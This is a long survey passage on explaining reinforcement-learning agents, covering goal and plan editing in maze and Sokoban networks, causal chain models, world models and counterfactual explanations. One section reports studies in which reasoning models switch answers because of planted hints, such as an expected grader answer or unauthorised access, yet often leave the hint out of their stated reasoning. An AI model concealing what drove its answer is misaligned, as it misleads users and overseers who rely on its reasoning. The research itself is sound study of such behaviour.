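Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). The agent had been trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese could be elsewhere and the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them.

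Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. It is irrelevant to an agent working out the shortest route, so this agent seems to be drawn to cheese that looks close. The agent has no single true goal, because it pursues different goals in different mazes.

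Among the 128 channels about halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the maze. To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their numbers with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

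They also edited the channels by hand. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

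The 11 channels that Mini and colleagues edited track where the cheese is, which the Causal XRL Framework would count as perception rather than as a goal. Editing them is much like moving the cheese in the agent's field of view. The researchers also calculated how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity, and subtracting this difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The experiments show that the apparent location of the cheese affects where the agent goes. To edit the goal separately, a researcher would have to leave that information intact and change what the agent does with it.

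Researchers found a pattern of activity that, when added, made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The pattern can therefore produce corner-seeking, but the agent's usual corner-seeking doesn't seem to depend on it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with the same ambiguity in a navigation task, where an agent that heads away from its target may have the right goal but a mistaken picture of its surroundings. The paper decodes both that picture and the agent's plan, so that researchers can judge the agent's behaviour against its own beliefs.

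### Editing a plan

The Sokoban experiments separate plans from perception more clearly, because Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route without changing its information about the boxes and targets. Besides the box pushes, they decoded the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. Either prediction could also be "never". Classifiers that used the network's activity did much better than classifiers that used only the board, which suggests that the plan was already present in that activity and not computed by the classifiers.

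A classifier may decode a plan that the agent doesn't use. Bush and colleagues tested for this with 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. Normally, the agent takes the short path. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short path, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they also tried random patterns of similar strength.

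| Layer edited | Walking: decoded pattern | Walking: random pattern | Pushing: decoded pattern | Pushing: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, so some of the successes may come just from disturbing the network. The first-layer results for pushing boxes are the least convincing, but in the third layer disturbance can't explain much of the effect. The agents also had to finish the puzzle, so the edits must have left their skills largely intact.

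Taufeeque and colleagues found that some of the earlier classifiers were much better at predicting the agent's moves than at controlling them. Edits based on a classifier for the agent's own movement produced the intended action only 21% of the time. Editing the movement channels directly raised this to 53%, which is probably an underestimate because these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. These classifiers had picked up activity that correlated with the plan but did not represent it.

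They also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels, which hold the plan, reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the connections between channels and worked out how the network builds a plan. It extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. If a path runs into a wall, a negative signal spreads back along the path and removes it. When several paths remain, the one with the strongest signal suppresses the others.

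The path channels don't represent the length of a path. A short path usually wins because it connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The penalty of 0.1 per step in training may explain why the network came to work this way, but when the agent chooses between paths, its choice depends on which one connects first, not on avoiding the penalty.

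### Reasons that a language model gives for another agent

Few users could do anything with a list of channels, and a language model can give them a reason in plain English. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, generate such reasons from an agent's recorded behaviour, without access to its network:

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the agent.
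2. Follow the tree for the current state and list the tests along the way, such as whether a room is unexplored or contains rubble.
3. Give a language model this list, a description of the task and some examples, and ask it to explain the action.

They tried this on simulated search-and-rescue robots that followed hand-written policies, so they knew each robot's real strategy. One robot removed rubble as soon as it found it, and another explored every room first. The most revealing cases were those where both strategies led to the same move. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy in these cases, as judged by an expert who checked 20 explanations for each combination.

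| Record of behaviour given to GPT-4 | Robot that removes rubble first | Robot that explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Sample of states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| None | 70% | 0% |

Without the decision tree, GPT-4 assumed that a rescue robot would remove rubble immediately. This happened to be true of one robot, so the 70% in the last row came from luck rather than knowledge of the robot. The tree corrected the assumption, but GPT-4 still identified the specific goal of the robot that explored first in only 35% of the ambiguous cases.

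Zhang and colleagues also checked the explanations by hand for invented information. Explanations based on the decision tree contained far less of it than the others. GPT-4's explanations sometimes contained more of it when the model was given a sample of states and actions than when it was given no record, apparently because it made fewer assumptions without one.

Users don't reliably catch these inventions. The researchers asked 29 people to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations, and found no significant relationship between what they marked and what was invented. In interviews, some participants said that an explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy but that they still liked it because it could have been true of a different robot.

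An explanation that follows the decision tree faithfully may still be wrong about the robot, because the tree can imitate the robot's choices while testing different features from those the robot uses. Zhang and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. A causal claim needs a further test. If the explanation is that the robot went east because a room there was unexplored, we should mark the room as explored and rerun the robot's own policy to see whether it still goes east.

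### Reasons that a language model gives for itself

Many developers now use RL to train language models to reason in writing before they answer. The model uses this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, when it produces its answer, so the reasoning can be a cause of the answer, unlike an explanation that another model adds later. The chain of thought may still leave out other causes.

Researchers look for omissions in a model's stated reasons by asking it the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". They select the cases in which the hint changes the answer to C, and so passes the but-for test. They then count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint.

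Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When Chen and colleagues used RL to make a model rely on hints more, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Hints in the text changed the answer as intended in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 70% of these. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was largely unrelated to model size. Young judged acknowledgment in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search settled the clear cases and a panel of three models judged the rest.

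| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |

The gap for the professor is probably large because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor's opinion. A chain of thought can mention the opinion and then give unrelated grounds for the answer, so a reader would not learn that the opinion was decisive. Differences in judging may also help explain why Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young adds that the new hints were more explicit and that the model may have changed between the two studies.

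A model may also switch to the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. On a hard question, almost any extra text might change a model's answer, sometimes to the hinted one. The model would then have no influence from the hint's content to acknowledge. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reduces this risk by using 100 online posts about personal disputes in which readers overwhelmingly blamed the person who wrote the post. The planted hint is that an expert disagrees with those readers, so a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer on its own.

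People who read only the final answer learn even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that the models often gave no reasons because the instructions asked for exactly one answer.

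If a chain of thought omits the hint, its other steps may still have caused the answer. The hint may have biased the reasoning, which then led to the answer, just as picking up the blue key affected the gridworld agent through the key it held. To test this, researchers have to change the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them, and according to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, checks whether the model carries them forward, and concludes that the influence of the reasoning depends on the task's difficulty.

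*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two ways a hint can influence a model's answer, directly from the question or through the written reasoning. The researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so it could get about 75% of the answers right by copying the hint. They then altered the hint's value, for example by doubling it or reversing its sign, and compared how the answer responded to the change in the question and to the change in the reasoning. As ordinary RL training continued, the answer depended increasingly on the hint in the question relative to the one in the reasoning. Several changes to the training procedure made the written reasoning more faithful.

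## Expected consequences: causal chains from action to reward

People often explain an action by its intended effect, such as saying that a taxi took the short road to arrive sooner. For an RL agent, this kind of explanation follows a chain of effects from the action, through changes in the environment, to a reward. Several methods learn such chains from an agent's experience and use them to answer users' questions. Even an accurate chain describes only how the environment responds to actions, and does not show whether the agent acted because of that response.

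### The action influence model

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the action influence model, a structural causal model whose arrows are labelled with actions. An arrow applies only when the agent takes that action, so a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. Every chain ends at a reward variable, which has no outgoing arrows.

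Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. It has four actions and nine variables.

| Action | Variables that influence the result | Variables that change |
|---|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | Workers | Supply depots |
| Build barracks | Workers | Barracks |
| Train marines (soldiers) | Supply depots, barracks | Number of marines |
| Attack | Number, health and location of marines; enemy location | Enemy units destroyed, enemy buildings destroyed |

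A person draws the arrows of the causal graph, and the program learns the equations by regression while the agent trains. It stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, then uses the step to update only the equations for that action. For example, a step in which the agent built a depot updates the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. Madumal and colleagues argue that rough equations are good enough for explanation, but they call the hand-drawn graph a weakness.

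A full chain can be too long for a user to follow. The researchers therefore define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps three parts of the chain:

- the variable that the action changes first, as the immediate reason
- the variables just before the reward variables
- the reward variables themselves, as the goal.

The causal chain for building a depot runs from depots to marines to destroyed units and buildings. This chain is short enough that the minimally complete explanation includes all of it.

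### Why supply depots and not barracks?

At one point in the game, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 marines, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The method answers as follows:

1. Trace the chain for the actual action: depots → marines → destroyed units and buildings.
2. Trace the chain for the alternative: barracks → marines → destroyed units and buildings.
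3. Use the learned equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. The result is the same state, but with 3 depots.
4. Compare the two cases. Only the number of depots differs, 1 against 3.
5. Fill in a template. The user reads that it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

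The final sentence leaves out both numbers, so the user doesn't learn that two more depots would supposedly have changed the choice. It does mention the goal, but both chains end there, so by Lipton's Difference Condition the goal can't explain why the agent chose one action rather than the other.

A researcher could test a claim about the agent, such as "With three depots, it would have built barracks," by restarting the game from the same state but with three depots. Madumal and colleagues instead tested whether their model could predict the agent's next action. They used each equation to predict a variable's next value, found the variable whose predicted value differed most from its current value, and assumed that the agent would take the corresponding action. With the best type of regression for each task, these predictions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the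 time in a walking task, whose continuous actions the model can't handle accurately.

The equations predict the agent's behavior only when combined with the assumption that it follows the best policy and takes whichever action makes the biggest difference. A high score suggests that this assumption works for a particular agent, but an agent could satisfy it without forecasting anything itself.

### Actions that enable later actions

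Some actions matter mainly because of what they make possible. For example, the StarCraft agent can't train marines until it has barracks. In what psychologists call an opportunity chain, one event enables a second, which then causes a third. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of an accident caused by slipping on ice, which water from an earlier storm made possible. The paper extends action influence models to cover such chains, after a study in which people explaining an agent's behaviour often mentioned its future actions.

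The extension has two more learned parts. A decision tree imitates the agent's policy, with no more leaves than the agent has actions, to keep the list of reasons short. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, predicts from the agent's recent states and actions which later action the current one enables. The explanation keeps only the tree's tests that are also on the causal chain, and adds the enabled action if it is on the chain. One resulting explanation is that the agent trains more marines because it has fewer than the optimal 18, and it needs them to enable an attack that will destroy units and buildings.

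The paper adds the decision tree because the original equations model the environment but not the agent's policy. Those equations explain "why an action would be a good idea", which may not be why the agent chose it.

For a why-not question, the method changes the state slightly to cross the tree's thresholds until the tree outputs the other action. In one example, the agent has 3 barracks and builds a depot. The tree tests for more than 2 barracks, and with 1.99 it would output "build barracks". This explanation is about the number of barracks, whereas the action influence model's explanation, for a slightly different state, was about the number of depots. Running the agent's own policy with each number changed would show which of them, if either, the policy responds to.

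The table compares how often the two methods predicted the agent's next action in six benchmark tasks.

| Task | Best action influence equations | Small decision tree | Tree of unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 86% | 97% | 97% |
| MountainCar | 70% | 89% | 87% |
| Taxi | 74% | 82% | 86% |
| Lunar Lander | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| BipedalWalker | 57% | 68% | 69% |
| StarCraft II | 95% | 97% | 86% |

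The small tree did better in every task, though by less than one percentage point in Lunar Lander. But like the tree that imitated the rescue robots, it may not test the features the agent uses.

These figures also don't measure the recurrent network's accuracy, because only the tree made the predictions. The network learned to predict the next action on the causal chain that the agent went on to take. Its predictions could therefore reflect the agent's habits rather than which actions enable others. If a taxi always signals before it turns, such a network could learn that signalling predicts turning, even though the taxi could turn without signalling. To test whether one action enables another, a researcher has to block the first and see whether the second is still possible.

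### Learning the arrows as well

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removed the need for a hand-drawn graph. Its world model predicts how the environment will change after an action, and includes an arrow from a current variable to a future one only if the current variable still helps predict the future one once all the other current variables are known. An attention component estimates which variables matter under each action, including continuous actions such as a throttle setting. To explain a choice, the method simulates several steps with the agent's policy and highlights every path that leads from the action to a reward.

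In a test environment with deliberately misleading correlations, the method recovered the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for attention alone. In a StarCraft II task that rewarded the agent for each new marine, it identified two actual rules of the game, that the agent needs supply depots before it can build barracks and that the number of depots limits the number of marines.

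But the model lacked the arrow showing that more workers bring in more money, because the agent had rarely tried building more workers. In this experiment the policy also learned from the model's simulations. If extra workers earned nothing in those simulations, training would have done little to reinforce building them. The model's mistake might then help explain the agent's behaviour, as the wrong forecasts did in Cliffworld. Adding the missing arrow and retraining the agent would test this.

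A missing arrow in a causal graph is harder to interpret when the policy was trained before the causal model. Yu and colleagues studied a Lunar Lander agent they had already trained and found no variable that influenced whether the lander came to rest. They explain that the agent's behaviour gave the model too little opportunity to learn such an influence, but they also conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the policy. Their explanation undermines this conclusion, because a gap in the model's data doesn't show what shaped the policy.

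### CausalXRL: a graph of strategic concepts

Labelling arrows with actions becomes awkward when one player controls many units at once. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, therefore drop the labels and look for causal links among concepts chosen by experts. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game between a blue and a red player, where the concepts are counts such as the number of blue barracks or red Heavy units. The method has four steps:

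1. Replay many games and record the concepts each time any of them changes.
2. For each pair of concepts, fit a model that predicts the change in one from the current value of the other and of all the remaining concepts. The model adds up the outputs of many small regression trees, each of which predicts a number by asking a few questions about its inputs.
3. Use this model to estimate how much raising the first concept would change the second if the others stayed the same. The model gives a range of estimates to reflect its uncertainty.
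4. Draw an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates are all positive or all negative.

The result is a global graph that covers all the games. A local version repeats the last two steps for a single moment and assigns a strength to each arrow.

The estimates in step 3 are causal only if the list of concepts includes every confounder, meaning every variable that affects both the supposed cause and its effect. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller assume it does. They had to add the game clock to the list because many quantities change together as a game goes on, and the method could otherwise have linked them. Other confounders may remain because unit counts don't include the units' positions. For example, the distance between two armies could affect both how many units blue has left and how many red is about to lose.

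The researchers measured fidelity by predicting the agent's action from the variables with arrows leading to it. They compared the method's accuracy with that of an ordinary decision tree, and its running time with that of FCI, the faster of two established methods for finding causal graphs.

| Task | Accuracy: decision tree | Accuracy: CausalXRL | Time: FCI | Time: CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
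| CartPole | 94.1% | 91.4% | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| Lunar Lander | 85.1% | 88.7% | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 88.3% | 90.2% | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 80.3% | 86.0% | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

This method needs less computation because it examines each pair of concepts once, so the number of steps grows in proportion to n² for n concepts. Methods like FCI test whether two variables are independent given various sets of other variables. In the worst case, their number of steps grows as nᵏ⁺², where k is the largest number of direct neighbours any variable has in the true graph.

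The accuracy figures have two limitations. The test used only cases in which the graph had found at least one cause of the action. The test graphs also included the action as a variable, whereas the MicroRTS graphs used as explanations link only unit counts, so accurate predictions from the test graphs give limited support to the explanatory ones.

The arrows also depend on the threshold in step 4. When the researchers raised it from 90% to 95%, the global graph lost five arrows, including the one from red barracks to red Heavy units. In the game, barracks produce Heavy units, so the stricter graph omits a real cause. At 99%, it also lost the arrows in both directions between blue Heavy and blue Ranged units. In a local graph, the researchers had interpreted this pair of arrows as a trade-off in the agent's production priorities.

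In the same local graph, blue Heavy units reduced the number of red Heavy units. The researchers checked this by having blue produce more Heavy units in a simulation, and one of them later destroyed a red Heavy unit. Because this was an intervention on the game, it supports the claim that Heavy units are useful against Heavy units, but it doesn't show that the agent builds them for that reason. The paper describes its graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour, not as an account of its internal reasoning.

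### What the world would have had to be like

A user who expected a different action may want to know what about the situation kept the agent from choosing it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) show the user a situation in which the agent would have taken that action. They start from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and action. They add a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the later state and the action that led to it, and train it on the same recorded experience in reverse order.

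To produce an explanation, the forward model first predicts the result of the action the user wanted. The reverse model then generates a state from which that action would have led to that result. Singh and colleagues tried this on agents that make coffee in a small grid world containing odd elements such as lava. They trained each agent in one unchanging world, then moved, blocked or removed an object. The generated image shows the scene that the agent's training would have led it to expect, so a user can compare it with the actual scene and look for the change.

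Unlike a forward model, the reverse model does contain information about the policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it should give to an earlier state s, given action a and later state s′, is

P(s | s′, a) ∝ d(s) × π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

Here d(s) is how often s appears in the recorded experience, π(a | s) is how often the agent took action a there, and P(s′ | s, a) is how often that led to s′. π(a | s) describes the agent's choices, but a large d(s) can outweigh it. Suppose state A makes up 90% of the records and the agent takes the action there 20% of the time, while state B makes up 10% and the agent always takes it. If the action leads to s′ equally often from both, the reverse model should rate A more likely than B by 18 to 10, even though the agent usually does something else in A.

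Running the policy on the generated state would reveal this problem, and RACCER runs such a check before it returns a state. The reverse model also depends on the range of the agent's experience. Singh and colleagues note that it may predict poorly when the user's alternative is very different from what the agent routinely explored.

World models are also limited when a user asks what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the taxi takes the short road, and the trip lasts 9 minutes instead of the usual 4. The long road normally takes 10. If rain slowed every road by 5 minutes, the long road would have taken 15 minutes that day, but if a lorry delayed only the short road, the long road would still have taken 10. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained on ordinary experience can't answer such questions by itself, however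 accurate it is, because each occasion reveals the result of only one action.

The paper's solution is to start from what actually happened:

estimated outcome of the alternative = observed outcome + prediction for the alternative − prediction for the actual action

For the taxi this gives 9 + 10 − 4 = 15 minutes, which is right for the rain but wrong for the lorry. The method works when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time, as with a boat's engine and a current. In four physical simulations, the model explained 86–96% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes with this method, up from 38–46% without it. The method helps someone judge whether a bad result came from a bad decision or bad luck, but it can't explain the decision, because the taxi chose its road before the delay occurred.

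### Whether the policy relies on the chain

A model of the environment, s′ = f(s, a), predicts the next state after an action, while a policy, a = π(s), selects the action. A researcher could learn f perfectly from an agent that acts at random, and the causal chains would be just as accurate. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nevertheless presents a learned model of state transitions as a way to understand why an agent takes specific actions. It reports a correlation of 0.994 as support for answering "what would happen if I took a different action?", which is a question about f.

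In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly disturb a policy's actions and measure the effect on its total reward. Because the disturbances are random, confounders are less of a concern than in recorded games. The results explain why a policy succeeds or fails, for example at robot table tennis, but not why it selects the actions it does.

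Suppose the short road was always on the left while a taxi was training, and its network learned to turn left. The chain "left → short road → early arrival → reward" is accurate, and a model built on it predicts every turn. If someone swaps the roads, the accurate chain begins with a right turn, but the taxi still turns left. The chain may have shaped the taxi's training, but the network doesn't use it to choose a turn.

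The same distinction gives two tests for the StarCraft agent. A researcher could change the rules so that depots no longer limit the number of marines, then retrain the agent several times. If the retrained agents built fewer depots, the chain would help explain why training produced the original policy. The researcher could also tell the original agent about the new rule, if it has an input for such information, and see whether its next move changes.

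Another approach is to record what an agent learns to expect. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that Q-values alone can't in general reveal this, because different futures can have the same value. A score of −10 might mean ten safe minutes or four minutes and a risk of crashing. They therefore train a second table, called a belief map, alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, it records how often the agent expects to visit every later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these expected visits by the rewards and adding them up gives the Q-value:

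Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a; s′, a′) × R(s′, a′), summed over later states s′ and actions a′

Yau and colleagues prove that this equality holds throughout training if both tables start at zero, but it isn't guaranteed for neural networks. In blackjack, they compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of past games. The poorly trained agent stopped taking cards early, and its belief map overestimated its chance of going over 21. A simulation of the real game would not have revealed this mistake. The agent chooses by its Q-values without using the belief map, so editing the map would not change its decisions. The map explains how training produced those values.

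Some agents may have to learn about consequences to perform well. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which researchers can extract from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their environment. These results are consistent with Yau and colleagues' proof, because choices across many goals reveal more than a single value does. But the theorem doesn't necessarily apply to an agent that pursues one goal, and the information in a policy may not affect a particular choice.

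The Sokoban experiments come closest to the missing test. For Bush and colleagues, an agent that plans must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The predicted direction of each box push is a forecast of a consequence, and editing those forecasts often made the agent push a box along a different route. The forecasts also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. During training, the forecasts became accurate at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given this extra time. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples in which the agent appeared to drop a route that wouldn't work. In a comparable experiment on the StarCraft agent, researchers would look for an internal forecast that more depots will allow more marines, change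 it, and check whether the agent still builds the depot.

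## External events, chance and other agents

The causal chains in the previous section describe what usually follows an action. On a particular taxi trip, ice, bad luck or another driver can change the result, and a passenger whose taxi has crashed will want an explanation of that trip. In the Causal XRL Framework, an event can change the agent's choice or lead directly to an outcome. An explanation has to separate the two, because ice may cause a crash without being the reason the taxi drove over it.

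### Causes of a choice and causes of an outcome

With a safety weight of 0.5 and a crash counted as 400 minutes, the short road scores −4 − 200 × (crash risk), and the long road scores −10. The scores are equal at a risk of 3%, so the taxi takes the short road whenever it estimates a lower risk.

Suppose the taxi bases its estimate on its last 100 icy trips, 2 of which ended in a crash. An event can then play three roles.

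| Role of the event | Example | Effect on this morning's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the state the taxi sees | A sensor reports thicker ice, which raises the estimate to 4% | Long road instead of short |
| Changes the risk the taxi has learned to expect | 4 of the last 100 icy trips ended in a crash, not 2 | Long road instead of short |
| Changes the outcome after the choice | The wheels slip on a bend | None |

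Suppose the taxi takes the short road at an estimated risk of 2% and crashes on the ice. Without the ice it would have arrived safely, so the ice caused the crash. But the ice was not a but-for cause of the choice, because without it the short road would have scored −4 and the taxi would still have taken it. If anything, the ice counted against the short road. The low estimate was a but-for cause of the choice, since the taxi would have taken the long road at any estimate above 3%. The estimate was therefore also a cause of the crash, through its effect on the choice.

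The taxi's estimate of the crash risk can also differ from the true rate. If 5% of trips on this road end in a crash and the taxi still estimates 2%, the true rate explains why taxis crash there so often, but not why this one chose the road. Gritting the road would prevent crashes without changing the taxi's route, while correcting the estimate would change it.

The crash doesn't show that the choice was a mistake, either. If the risk really was 2%, the short road was the better choice by the designer's scores, and the passenger was unlucky. But an event that comes too late to affect one choice can affect later ones. If the taxi keeps learning, this crash raises its estimate to 3 in 101, just under the threshold. A crash on the next icy trip would raise it to 4 in 102, and the taxi would switch to the long road.

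### Would the taxi have crashed anyway?

The passenger may ask whether the long road would have been safer. In this example it would have been, because the long road has no crash risk. It is harder to say whether the taxi would have crashed if it had driven slowly over the ice. Driving slowly cuts the risk from 2% to 0.5%, but the 0.5% applies to a new trip. On this trip something made the wheels slip, and it might have made them slip at a lower speed too.

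To ask about one past trip, a researcher has to keep its chance factors as they were. In a structural causal model, each step has the form

next state = g(state, action, u)

where u stands for everything random in that step, such as the exact position of a patch of ice. The researcher works out which values of u fit what happened, replaces the action, and runs the equation again with those values. Deng and colleagues picture this as two copies of the model, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world, that share the same exogenous variables.

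The difficult step is working out u, because the taxi's records give the crash risk at each speed but not how chance produces the crashes. All three models in the table imply a 2% risk at normal speed and 0.5% at low speed.

| How chance works | Probability that the slow taxi would also have crashed |
|---|---|
| One draw sets how slippery the road is, and a slow taxi crashes only in the worst quarter of the cases where a faster one would | 25% |
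| Each speed has its own separate draw | 0.5% |
| Slow taxis crash only when faster ones wouldn't, for example because someone hits them from behind | 0% |

More trips wouldn't show which model is right, because the taxi makes each trip at only one speed. Even a perfect experiment that chose speeds at random would only confirm the 2% and the 0.5%. The researcher has to know something else about how these crashes happen, or make an assumption.

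### Finding a better sequence of actions

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) make such an assumption in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* to explain how a whole sequence of decisions could have gone better. They use the Gumbel-max model, which adds a random bonus to the logarithm of each possible next state's probability and selects the state with the highest total. The bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, so each state is selected with its original probability. To study a past episode, the researchers draw 1,000 sets of bonuses that produce the observed state, then reuse them with a different action. For the crashed taxi, which has only two possible outcomes, this model gives the 25% in the first row of the table.

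The model's main attraction is a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the taxi arrived safely at normal speed. Driving slowly makes a safe arrival more likely and a crash less likely, so the model rules out a crash had the taxi driven slowly. Drawing the outcome separately for each speed would give this odd result a 0.5% chance.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then look for the best alternative sequence that differs from the real one in at most k actions. A doctor reviewing a failed treatment can learn more from two or three changed decisions than from an entirely different course of treatment. The search works backward from the end of the episode. Let V(s, r, c) be the best total reward to expect from state s with r steps left and c changes still allowed. If the agent actually took action a at this step, there are two options:

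- keep a, for R(s, a) + the average of V(next state, r − 1, c)
- switch to the best other action a′, for R(s, a′) + the average of V(next state, r − 1, c − 1)

V(s, r, c) is the larger of the two. When c is 0, only the first option remains. The averages use probabilities conditioned on what happened in this episode. Because the observed states only partly determine the bonuses, the episode could have continued in several ways after a change. The method therefore returns a policy that chooses the remaining changes based on how the episode unfolds, and a user may see several different explanations of one episode.

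The researchers applied this to records of 73 patients who had each received 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of the depression, on five levels, and the action was the therapist's choice among 11 topics. Changing up to three actions improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients, which suggests that most therapists had chosen well. For one patient, the improvement was 9.5%. The suggested changes replaced some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, particularly when the patient's depression had started to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial considered this sensible, because restructuring thoughts is very difficult for severely depressed patients.

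These explanations of an outcome identify sessions that might have gone better, but they don't show why the therapist chose those topics. They also depend on the assumption that nothing outside the records influenced both the topic and the patient's progress. If therapists moved to a certain topic when they sensed that a patient was about to improve, the improvement would be attributed to the topic.

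### Continuous states

Blood pressure and travel time don't come in five levels. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, extend the method to such quantities by assuming that each observed step reveals its chance factor exactly. In their experiments, the equation is

next state = h(s, a) + φ(s, a) × u

where h is the expected result of the action and φ is how strongly chance affects it. Suppose the short road takes 4 minutes on average with φ = 2, and today it took 9. Then u = (9 − 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5. If the long road takes 10 minutes on average with φ = 1, it would have taken 12.5 minutes today. The method in the previous section that adds the same delay to either road would give 15.

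Each alternative sequence now has exactly one outcome, but finding the best sequence becomes harder. With a fixed list of states, the backward search can reuse its results whenever two sequences lead to the same state, which almost never happens when states are continuous. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the continuous problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They use A* search, which explores the most promising sequences first. To judge how promising a sequence is, it calculates an upper limit on the reward still available, assuming that similar patients who receive the same treatment and have the same luck will develop similarly. For 12 steps and three changes, there are more than 3 million possible sequences, and the search did about as much work as checking 7,355 of them.

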